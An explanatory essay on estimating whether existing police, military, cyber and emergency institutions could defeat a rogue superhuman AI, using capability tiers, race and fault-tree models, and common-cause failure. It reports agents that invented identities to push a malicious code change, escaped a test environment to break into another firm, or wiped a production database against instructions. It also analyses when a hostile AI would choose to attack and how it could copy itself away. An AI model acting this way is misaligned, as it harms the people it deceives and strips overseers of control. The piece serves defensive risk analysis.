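# Could existing police, military and security institutions defend society against a superhuman AI? How to estimate the probability

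## The question and the institutions it concerns

A superhuman AI is an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at most of the tasks that matter in a conflict, such as hacking, planning, research and persuasion. A rogue AI is one that acts outside anyone's control and against human interests. If a system were ever both, society would start defending itself with the institutions it already has: police forces, armies, intelligence services, computer-security agencies, emergency planners and public health laboratories. The question is how likely these institutions would be to defeat it with the laws, equipment, plans and defensive AI they have in late 2026, assuming no new protective programme.

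The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked almost exactly this in June 2023. In Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he invited experts to put probabilities on four statements, all on the assumption that regulation does not change. Statement A is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is that someone then deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic task. C is that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals nobody intended. D is that, even so, "we will be able to protect ourselves from catastrophe using existing defensive measures". He combined them like this:

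risk ≈ P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The expression in square brackets is the chance that B or C happens, provided the two are independent. The last factor is the chance that the defence fails. Because it multiplies everything before it, raising the estimate of P(D) from 50% to 90% cuts the estimated total risk to a fifth, whatever the other estimates are.

### Being attacked and losing are different events

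Whether society would survive an attack by a hostile AI depends on detection, electricity supply, police work and vaccines, which people who study whether an AI would turn hostile often know little about. Their subject is training, goals and oversight, which are often just as unfamiliar to people who know about society's defences. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that AI systems "for some weird reason" coordinate to overthrow humanity and considers only who would win, so even readers who find the assumption absurd can learn from it.

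The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the two events separately. It assumes that people have strong reasons to build capable AI agents and that safe agents are much harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive. On those assumptions, it gives a 65% probability that some agents would seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. If that happened, it gives a 40% probability that the damage would grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. The remaining 60% does not estimate how well existing institutions would protect society, because Carlsmith was looking ahead to 2070 and allowed for a society that learns from smaller failures, recalls products, passes laws and bans some systems outright. He also asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate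 of catastrophe from about 5% to above 10%, without saying which of the component estimates had changed.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines C as a specified catastrophe caused through AI, and Q as the probability that humanity avoids every permanent, existential outcome once C has happened. (This C is an event, not Bengio's statement.) The probability of both the catastrophe and a permanent outcome is then P(C) × (1 − Q). This doesn't require assuming independence, because Q is conditional on C. The total existential risk also includes a second term for existential outcomes that arrive without a catastrophe, such as a slow and permanent loss of human influence to AI systems that nobody ever fights. An estimate of society's defences against attack provides almost no information about that term, and leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero.

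The two probabilities can be defined separately, but they influence each other. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned AI may have strategic reason to behave well until seeking power openly is worth the risk of detection. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects strong defences to help deter such an AI, since they would make a takeover harder to plan and so less attractive. Both points imply that the attacks that occur will tend to be ones the AI had reason to think it could win. Anyone who assumes an attack at a random moment will therefore probably overestimate the defence. The exception is an AI that takes the risk early because it is about to be replaced.

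### What an AI consists of and how it acts

An AI agent is an AI system that people have equipped to act as well as to answer. It can browse the web, write and run programs, send messages and spend money, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last. The agent runs on model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies that file and has enough computing hardware can run the AI. For this reason, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to strengthen the security around model weights in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Most of the hardware is in data centres, large buildings that hold specialised chips and draw as much electricity as a town.

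Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the machines that trained one AI can afterwards run a great many copies at once. Cold Takes, using a forecaster's cost estimates and assuming a first human-level system in about 2036, estimated that several hundred million copies could run for a year, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, wrote of hundreds of thousands. The two figures differ by a factor of about a thousand, but even the lower one exceeds the number of police officers in most countries. Bengio notes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that the copies also have an advantage over any human organisation, because they can pool what each of them learns over fast connections, whereas people have to explain things to one another in words.

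An AI could do all of this without a robot body, because much of what matters in a modern country, from bank transfers to hospital records, already runs over networks. For the rest, it can pay, deceive or persuade people. Bengio remarks that organised criminals would probably do well-paid work without ever learning that an AI was paying. There is some small-scale evidence of this behaviour. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents through 122 attempts at cyber-security tasks and found that they overstepped the permitted limits in ten. In the most serious case, described in Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*, an agent looked up the maintainers of a real software project, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept a malicious change. The institute stopped the test and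 found no harm to anyone. It had deliberately loosened some safeguards, so the episode shows that an agent can try this method but shows very little about how often it would work.

### What the existing institutions are for

Police forces enforce criminal law against people. Officers gather evidence and arrest suspects, and courts fine or imprison the guilty. Much of the protection comes from the threat of punishment, which deters other people from committing crimes. Armed forces keep other states from seizing territory or coercing a government because they can destroy an attacker's forces and, if they have nuclear weapons, its cities. Intelligence services use informants, intercepted messages and satellite pictures to try to find out what foreign governments and terrorist groups intend before they act.

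Cyber agencies are newer. Congress created the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018, and it helps civilian departments and the mostly private owners of power grids, pipelines and hospitals protect their networks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, has done similar work since 2016. Neither can arrest anyone. CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies, but it can mostly only advise private companies. In October 2026, CISA and two other US agencies published ten practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, all of them voluntary according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

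Emergency managers and public health services, by contrast, usually face no opponent who could study their plans. Their work follows a cycle, which China's Emergency Response Law divides into four phases: preparing for emergencies and preventing them, watching for signs of one and issuing warnings, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding afterwards. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a Chinese standards committee has adopted a similar scheme for AI emergencies. Even without an opponent, a plan can fail because it was written for a different threat. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it failed to anticipate a virus that spreads through people without symptoms. When American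 emergency planners did prepare for an opponent, it was usually a terrorist, and 12 of their 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism.

### Which assumptions an AI breaks

Apart from the emergency and health services, these institutions all plan for much the same enemy: people, alone or in organisations, who act at human speed and can be located, deterred, arrested or killed. Bengio wrote in 2023 that society's protections against crime developed as defences against humans, and that nobody knows how well they would work against a stronger intelligence.

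Copies of one AI can run on rented machines in several countries under several false names, so there may be no single address to raid or bomb. Carlsmith observes that such an opponent may lack the "return address" that nuclear deterrence needs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a second weakness of deterrence, which is that fines and prison work on someone who values money and liberty, and AI agents by default value neither. Building agents that care about their own freedom could address this, but it would also give them a reason to resist being switched off.

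Arresting an AI faces legal as well as technical obstacles. A crime traditionally requires someone with legal personhood and intent, and an AI has no such standing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that even if a legislature gave an AI that standing, a new instance with a new identity could repeat the offence the day after the punishment. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that Australia's review of an intrusion into a government health-statistics site recommended revising criminal law, because an AI agent had exceeded its task with no malicious person behind it. Killing has no close equivalent either, since deleting one copy of an AI achieves little while another copy runs, whereas the death of a commander can cripple an army.

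Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and a police warrant or a cabinet meeting takes hours at best. Bengio notes that computer defences are designed for one carefully written piece of hostile code at a time, and might face a great variety of them at once. Detectives and intelligence analysts also rely on long experience of how people behave, and *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) leaves open whether theories of crime developed for humans will predict what AI agents do.

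Existing institutions would still have useful means of acting against a superhuman AI. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, power, factories and robots as things an AI at global scale depends on, and states know how to cut off, seize or guard all five. They can also arrest its human helpers as easily as anyone else. Building a weapon or moving goods takes time however fast the AI plans, and Carlsmith adds that the world's infrastructure suits humans first. Security specialists interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) go further and argue that established controls can largely manage the hacking threat from AI agents. This view is reasonable for today's agents, but whether it extends to superhuman ones depends on the control. Measures that restrict access, money, equipment or electricity may still work against an AI, although those that act on an opponent's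 fear or body largely fail.

An early attempt to check this fit reached a similar conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a set of scenarios. For biological and cyber attacks, existing institutions could supply part of the response at short notice. For loss of control they mostly could not, and some of those scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. The researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two per item, and consider them tentative. The problem of who would be responsible is easier to see. Mengesha and colleagues ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers tonight, which agency would be responsible, and what law would allow anyone to order the machines shut off.

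### Who needs the answer

Forecasters of AI risk need this probability because every overall estimate of the risk includes a guess about defence, even if the guess is unstated. Sanger and Volz reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction within a decade above 10%. That figure covers both the chance of an attack and the chance of losing to it, so two people could give the same figure while disagreeing about both chances.

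Governments need an estimate of this probability to decide what to protect, and they need it early because legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) stresses. Standard planning tools help little. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, so it can exclude a rogue AI before anyone has asked what would stop it. Developers face the question most immediately. A company about to release a model is relying partly on the police, network defenders and the health service to cope if the model misbehaves, and if it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back.

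Until recently, this question came up mostly in philosophy and planning exercises. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems without being ordered to. They were pursuing a test objective, and their actions fell far short of an attack on society, but they gave police, military and security institutions their first real cases. By October, a British minister was calling a breach of the country's cyber defences likely (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*).

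An estimate must first define how capable the AI is and what counts as a successful defence, because the final number is meaningless if either is vague. The probability can then be split into parts. Three parts follow the course of an attack: whether anyone notices and traces it in time, whether governments can decide and act, and whether engineers can shut the AI down and remove its copies. Others cover the routes by which an AI could do irrecoverable harm, through computer networks, money and recruited people, or weapons and pathogens. It makes sense to combine the parts, and to ask which investments would change the result, only when each part has its own evidence.

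## Specifying the adversary and what counts as a successful defence

The probability of a successful defence is undefined until the person estimating it specifies how capable the AI is, what resources it starts with, how long the contest lasts and which outcomes count as success. For example, society would almost certainly defeat an AI agent that escaped onto one rented server with no money and an hour before someone noticed. That agent would have far better odds if it already ran in a million copies on its developer's machines and had a year to prepare.

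### Three tiers of capability

Three levels of capability are enough to separate the cases that would look most different to a defender.

| Tier | What the AI can do | What holds it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Matches human experts at most tasks that matter in a conflict, in very many copies | Has few ideas that a good human expert would not have; needs existing technology and human industry |
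| 2 | Beats the best human teams at those tasks | Still needs existing technology, and factories and laboratories that humans run |
| 3 | Invents decisive new technology, as physicists did with the atomic bomb | Physical law, and the time that experiments and construction take |

A single copy of a tier 1 AI is no better than a good specialist, and the AI is superhuman only because of the number and speed of its copies. Defenders can foresee much of what it might try by asking human experts what they would do in its place. They would still know the tools available to a tier 2 AI but could not count on foreseeing its plan, and with a tier 3 AI they might not recognise the tools either.

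The AI systems of late 2026 are around the bottom of tier 1, though their abilities are uneven. In the OpenAI break-in and the UK AI Security Institute's July test, agents hacked and tried to manipulate a stranger. A campaign against society would also require an AI to keep hardware for months, pay for it and hide from people looking for it, and neither case shows an AI doing this. An AI could well reach tier 2 in hacking long before it does in anything else, so one strong test result is not enough to assign the whole system to a tier.

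### Starting resources and the time window

Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. How much it would control at the outset depends on how people have used AI until then. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, expects companies to put huge numbers of AIs to work throughout the economy, where some might operate robots or military drones. He thinks a more cautious world, which keeps human-level AI to a tiny share of its computers, is in many ways more dangerous, because a single escaped AI would find plenty of servers to rent or break into and little competition for them.

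A reasonable baseline between these cases gives the AI a few hundred thousand copies running on machines that other people own, an internet connection, a few million dollars, and no weapons, factories or laboratories. These figures are assumptions, but using the same ones for all three tiers separates the effect of capability from the effect of a head start.

The clock should start at the AI's first hostile step, even if nobody sees it, because months of quiet preparation may decide the result. One year is a workable length. It gives governments time to do more than improvise, and it is short enough that the AI may still be in the tier where it began. Some contests will remain open when the year ends. If S is the probability that humans are in control and have contained the AI by then, U the probability that the contest is undecided, and S′ the probability that humans win from that later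 position, then

P(success) = S + U × S′

S′ needs a separate estimate, because by then the AI may have more hardware and allies, or may have moved up a tier.

### Which outcomes count as success

A defence succeeds if humans keep or regain control of their institutions, whatever the losses. This is a low standard, since even a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would count as a success if it ended with the AI contained. Published definitions of "loss of control" set different thresholds, so a probability based on one of them needs to be converted before it can be used to estimate the chance of a successful defence.

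The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that, on a literal reading, this has already happened, because a coding system wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that Bengio chairs, set a much higher threshold. It required that there be no clear path to regaining control, so the coding incident would not qualify, as nobody had trouble regaining control of that system. The 2026 edition speaks of cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". For an estimate of defence, those are opposite results, because a defence that regains control has succeeded, even at extreme cost.

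Stix and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, built a scale from the scenarios that other writers had described. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. Their scale has three categories:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, which is the inflation-adjusted threshold at which a 2011 US risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.
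- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, human extinction being the main example. The other four scenarios belong here.

Although money is a convenient measure of damage, it is a poor measure of who is in charge. The researchers wanted to plot severity against persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, but they had no separate figures for persistence and used each scenario's cost for both. Their chart therefore has no place for an AI that does little damage but that nobody can remove. They also left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. The range for bounded loss of control is also extremely broad, from $1.4 billion to almost $550 trillion (the top of their scale),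 a factor of about 400,000.

A defence counts as successful if humans end up in charge, even after deviation or bounded loss of control. It counts as a failure if there is strict loss of control or if an AI permanently rules over a living population. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a case in which an AI kills 1% of the world's population and frightens everyone else into submission. About 80 million people would die, a smaller share of humanity than died in the Second World War, but the defence would have failed because people would no longer govern themselves.

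A government may want a stricter standard, such as fewer than a million deaths or damage below the $1.4 billion line. Any stricter standard lowers the probability of a successful defence, especially at tier 1, where an AI with little chance of taking over might still do great harm before it loses. Governments may also not agree that a contest has begun. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

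### How much intelligence is worth in a conflict

Even with all four specifications fixed, informed people disagree widely about who would win, mostly because they disagree about what extra intelligence makes possible. Karnofsky argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, simply because there could be so many of them.

His estimate of several hundred million copies starts from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training the system takes 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary calculations a chip performs) and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power that went into training could then run copies for

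10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 3.2 × 10^8 years of running time, enough to run 320 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million.

A tenfold change in either input changes the number of copies tenfold. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the forecast's central estimate, and that the training run is ten times as large as the forecast expected anyone to be able to afford in 2036. Using the forecast's figure for either input gives 32 million copies, and using both gives about 3 million. However, Karnofsky expects that the forecast's central assumptions, taken together and with a later arrival date, would give more copies than his own.

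Who controls the machines matters more than either input. The figure of 320 million is for a developer using all the computing power that went into training. An AI that obtained a thousandth of that power could run 320,000 copies, which is close to Bengio's figure and the baseline above. Karnofsky expects it would then grow by earning money, renting more hardware and finding ways to run more copies on the same chips. He may be right that all of this is possible, but earning money and renting hardware would also give a bank or cloud provider a chance to notice.

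Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs coordinate with one another, and he thinks humanity's position is worst if the AIs people were relying on for help join the attack. If those systems stayed loyal, the defenders could have the advantage in numbers, because they own most of the world's computers. *Option control* examines a stronger hypothesis, that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent. Whether this is true depends heavily on how well computer networks would withstand attack.

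Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, base their argument on the quality of the AI's thinking. In an online supplement, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they conclude that if governments screened all DNA synthesis and rebuilt the internet's security, the effort "almost surely wouldn't work" against a superintelligence. They argue that any channel through which the AI could do good would also let it do harm, and that if people closed the obvious channels it would find another, perhaps by starting a religion or equipping a hidden laboratory with robots. They think it would most likely use a channel that nobody can anticipate today.

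*What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), by RAND's Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, sets out a framework for finding limits that hold at any level of intelligence. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on this work and group the limits under three headings. Computational complexity makes some problems impractical for any computer to solve. Information theory limits what anyone can learn from a message or a signal. Physics limits what an agent can do to matter, and how fast. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that safeguards built on these limits could delay and expose even a superintelligent attacker, though they do not expect a perfect defence.

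There are also limits to what an attacker can predict. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* traces some of this error to uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which no amount of intelligence can remove. A plan that depends on a long chain of predicted events will therefore often fail. But an attacker doesn't need to predict everything if it can see what has gone wrong and adjust faster than a government can make decisions.

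In a related 2022 essay, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI will not take over the world by playing "3-dimensional chess". They expect returns on long-range planning to diminish in a noisy world, so humans using AI tools for short-term tasks would keep up with an AI that plans for itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They think a very clever AI is not yet dangerous without access to money, machines or authority, and that society can withhold that access.

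A common reply to arguments from limits is that the less intelligent party cannot tell which limits are real. The SSC Podcast (2025) compares humanity to a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans in a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders or helicopters. Helicopters don't break any physical law, so the chimpanzee's mistake was about what the law allowed. Similarly, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers an AI unlikely to break results such as Claude Shannon's bounds on concealing information, and more likely to find unexpected ways round the assumptions of a system that relies on them. Human attackers already do this. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that the Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap, the physical separation meant to keep a computer unreachable.

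The weight of these arguments varies greatly by tier. At tier 1, the main danger is the large number of AI copies that Karnofsky describes. The unforeseeable channel is a minor danger, because the AI thinks of roughly what human experts think of. Fundamental limits matter little, since a shortage of money, hardware or willing helpers would stop such an AI long before the laws of physics did. Barak and Edelman's argument is also most convincing at this tier, provided the defenders can trust their own AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction fits this tier best too, and much of the result would depend on how much hardware the AI held before anyone noticed.

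Better planning starts to matter at tier 2. The AI could combine familiar methods in ways that no human team had prepared for, which makes Yudkowsky and Soares's warning more persuasive. But in their own examples the AI would still depend on people, because a religion needs followers and a hidden laboratory needs suppliers. Both leave traces that police and intelligence services know how to look for. Nobody has evidence on how far better planning would make up for this dependence, and careful people could reasonably disagree more about tier 2 than about either of the other tiers.

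At tier 3 the distinction between intelligence and power no longer holds, because a new weapon or manufacturing method is itself a source of power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. A defender might then be like an army of 1925 facing the weapons of 2025. Fundamental limits would still apply, but they would do little to protect existing institutions, which rarely build their defences close to those limits. The best reason for hope is that the AI has to reach tier 3 first. Forethought's estimate concerns research across a whole economy, and a hidden AI with access to only a few laboratories would probably progress far more slowly. Society is most likely to face a tier 3 adversary if it has already given AI systems the laboratories and factories they need to reach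 that tier.

### Why a weak AI might attack early

Karnofsky compares hostile AIs to a revolutionary movement that mostly avoids isolated, doomed uprisings and waits until it can win. If all hostile AIs waited, most attacks would come from tiers 2 and 3. But waiting makes sense only for an AI that expects to still be running later, and developers often replace their models within months.

The choice can be put in a simple inequality. Let p₁ be the AI's chance of winning if it attacks now, p₂ its chance if it attacks later, and q the chance that it lasts until then without its developer replacing, retraining or catching it. An AI that cares only about winning, and to which every other outcome is worth nothing, does better by attacking now whenever

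p₁ > q × p₂

Suppose an AI would have a 60% chance of winning if it attacked in two years, but only a 10% chance of lasting that long. Waiting gives it a 6% chance of winning overall, so it does better to attack now if its chance today is higher than that. An AI with a 10% chance of winning today would therefore attack, even though it expected to lose.

Other assumptions favour waiting. The AI may expect its successor to share its goals, or it may know that its developer keeps old model weights and might run them again. It may also prefer being replaced to whatever would follow a failed attack. An AI can also misjudge its chances in either direction. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an early attack. A model that its developer has put in charge of automated AI research secretly sends copies of itself over the internet, and the developer's staff find out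 and alert the public. The scenario depends on the model deciding to act before it has any great advantage over the people it would have to beat.

The overall estimate is an average over the tiers, weighted by how likely an attack is to come from each, so the possibility of early attacks changes it. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a successful defence is 90% at tier 1, 50% at tier 2 and 10% at tier 3. With equal weights, the average is 50%. If early attacks raise the weight of tier 1 to 60% and leave 30% for tier 2 and 10% for tier 3, the average rises to 70%, even though the institutions are no more capable. The higher figure would apply only to the first attack, because a society that defeated a weak AI and went on building stronger ones would face its next opponent at a higher tier.

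## Breaking the probability into parts

Society has never fought a superhuman AI, so there is no record of how often society would win at any of the three tiers. But there are records of smaller things, such as how long intruders stay hidden in a company's network or how quickly governments have used emergency powers. Splitting the probability into parts lets us use this evidence. There are several ways to split it, depending on whether we take the deciding factor to be how fast each side moves, how many ways in the AI has, or how often it can try.

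### Defence as a race

Once an AI attacks, the defenders have to notice it, decide to act and shut it down, in that order. Meanwhile, the AI works towards entrenchment, the point after which nobody can remove it without unacceptable losses. The response is in time if the defenders complete all three stages before the AI reaches that point.

The simplest model gives each of these times an exponential distribution, which means that a stage is equally likely to end on any given day if it has not ended yet. Let μᵢ be the daily rate of stage i and λ the daily rate of entrenchment, each of them equal to 1 divided by the average time in days. While stage i is under way, the chance that it ends before the AI is entrenched is μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ). An exponential process has no memory, so the same contest starts afresh at each stage and the chances multiply:

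P(response in time) = μ₁/(μ₁ + λ) × μ₂/(μ₂ + λ) × μ₃/(μ₃ + λ)

If each stage takes 10 days on average and entrenchment takes 90 days, each factor is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.011) = 0.9, and the product is about 0.73. One slow stage can greatly reduce the product. If the government took 90 days on average to decide, its factor would fall to 0.5 and the product to about 0.4, even if the detectives and engineers still took 10 days each.

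A response that takes 30 days on average comes too late more than a quarter of the time against an AI that needs 90 days on average to entrench itself, because the exponential distribution gives the AI about a 10% chance of doing so within the first ten days. If entrenchment always took exactly 90 days, the same response would be in time more than 99% of the time. The exponential distribution suits an AI that is waiting for a chance opportunity, such as an official willing to help it. A fixed time is closer to the truth for an AI that has to build something.

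Both versions also hold the rates constant, which is a common weakness. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models describe one attack against one fixed set of defences, whereas real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. They think a model could feasibly include this adaptation, but with more parameters and more uncertainty. It is easier to keep the model simple and redo the estimate often.

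### Many routes and many attempts

The race formula leaves out how the AI would do its harm. To include this, list the attack routes, such as computer networks, recruited people and pathogens, and estimate the probability qᵢ that the AI succeeds by route i. The AI needs only one success, so the defence has to hold on every route:

P(no route succeeds) = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

If the AI has five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the probability that it fails on all of them is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the routes were perfectly correlated, so that it succeeded on all or none, the probability would be 0.90. The true value is probably in between, since an AI that can outwit network defenders is likely to be good at deceiving bank clerks too. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about the steps of a cyberattack: an AI that is good at writing malware is probably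 also good at evading detection. They add that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified.

No list of routes is complete, and every missing route makes the defence look better than it is. One remedy is to add an "other" route with its own probability. At tier 3, where the AI may invent its own tools, that probability could easily be the largest on the list.

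The AI can also try a route more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the defence survives n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A defence that stops 95% of attempts will therefore probably fail at least once in 20 attempts, since its chance of stopping them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

That calculation treats the 5% as known and constant. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance the method can never work and a 50% chance it works one time in ten. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, but the defence now has a 56% chance of surviving twenty attempts, because every attempt fails if the method can't work. The defence's chance of survival falls if the AI learns from its mistakes. If the AI's chance of success began at 5% and rose by one percentage point after each failure, the defence would survive all twenty attempts only about 4% of the time.

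Failed attempts also give the defenders a chance to notice the AI. If they shut it down after its fifth attempt, the defence survives with probability 0.95⁵, about 0.77, instead of 0.36 after twenty attempts. A fast response therefore helps partly by limiting how many times the AI can try.

### Fault trees and common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers have combined probabilities like these for half a century. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use fault trees on a large scale. A fault tree starts with the outcome to avoid, called the top event, and branches downwards into the events that could cause it. Branches meet at an OR gate if any one of the lower events is enough to cause the one above, and at an AND gate if all of them have to happen. Attack routes therefore meet at an OR gate, while layers of defence on the same route meet at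 an AND gate because the AI has to get past every one.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for AI. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Six conditions have to hold together:

- such an AI is possible
- people build the first version, which then improves itself
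- containment fails
- people's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals

An estimate of society's defences assumes that a capable, hostile AI is already active, so most of these conditions are met and the main uncertainty is whether containment fails. In the containment branch, Barrett and Baum include restrictions built into the AI, other AIs that police it, and humans with enhanced abilities. They leave out containment by the rest of society, which would include police forces and armies, and they assign no probability to any branch.

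For the branch on safe goals, Barrett and Baum were unsure how the parts combine, so they drew gates labelled "AND/OR?". The choice between AND and OR can matter more than any single probability. Suppose that each of four safeguards independently fails 30% of the time. If one working safeguard is enough, the chance of disaster is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If safety requires all four to work, the chance is 76%. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each gate being the right one. Equal weights would give a 38% chance of disaster in this example.

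Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is valid only if the defences fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one event defeats several of them at once, as when a power cut silences the alarms, the telephones and the police dispatcher. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling these failures to the same 1975 reactor study, and explain that they can cancel the benefit of backups. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

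For cases in between, engineers often use the beta-factor model. It allows only two kinds of failure, as PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a software manual, explains: one component fails alone, or the whole group fails at once. If each of k layers fails with probability q, and a fraction β of those failures come from the shared cause, then

P(all layers fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ᵏ

With three layers, q = 10% and β = 10%, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 + 0.0007, or about 1.1%. If the layers were independent, it would be 0.1%. A shared cause behind one failure in ten therefore makes total failure about eleven times as likely, and adding a fourth layer would hardly reduce that probability. Shared causes also matter at nuclear plants, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that a raised potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of what makes a fault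 significant.

An attack by an AI would probably be worse than a reactor fault in this respect, because the AI would look for weaknesses that several defences share. The defenders' own AI tools could create such a weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different AI models become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favours models that resemble it. If banks, police forces and network defenders all relied on similar models, the same trick might work on all of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent layers of defence, but considers them unlikely to be enough on their own because this approach focuses on preventing accidents.

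Correlation can hurt or help the defence, depending on where it occurs. If the layers guarding a single route are correlated, the defence is weaker because a backup tends to fail along with the layer it backs up. Correlation between routes helps, as long as the individual probabilities stay the same, because the AI's successes are then concentrated in fewer contests and it succeeds on no route in the rest. Simply lowering the final figure to allow for correlation may therefore move it in the wrong direction.

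### Joining the race to the routes

The most important factor that the routes share is the response itself. Containing the AI within a week makes every route less dangerous, and failing to contain it makes every route more so. It therefore makes sense to treat the response separately and estimate the routes twice, once with an effective response and once without:

P(defence) = r × s₁ + (1 − r) × s₀

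Here r is the probability of an effective response in time, which the race formula can give. The probability that no route succeeds is s₁ with such a response and s₀ without one. The formula combining these three numbers is exact even if the response and the routes are not independent, so any error comes from the numbers.

The value of s₁ is below 1 because the AI may do irrecoverable harm before anyone contains it. The value of s₀ can be above zero for two reasons. An AI that nobody can remove may still fail to take power, just as some states have governed for decades alongside criminal organisations they could not destroy. People may also eventually remove the AI after losses they would once have thought unbearable, which still counts as a successful defence.

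As an illustration, take r = 0.73 from the race and five routes, each of which succeeds 2% of the time if the response is effective and 30% of the time if it is not. Within each case, treat the routes as independent. Then s₁ is 0.98⁵, about 0.90, and s₀ is 0.7⁵, about 0.17, so

P(defence) = 0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.17 ≈ 0.70

Averaged over both cases, each route succeeds a little under 10% of the time. Multiplying the average failure rates as if the routes were independent gives 0.60, which is ten percentage points too low because a shared response makes the routes' outcomes correlated.

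The formula also shows how much a faster response would help. Raising r by ten percentage points raises P(defence) by ten points times (s₁ − s₀), which is about seven points in this example. If the routes were equally dangerous with and without a response, a faster response would not change P(defence).

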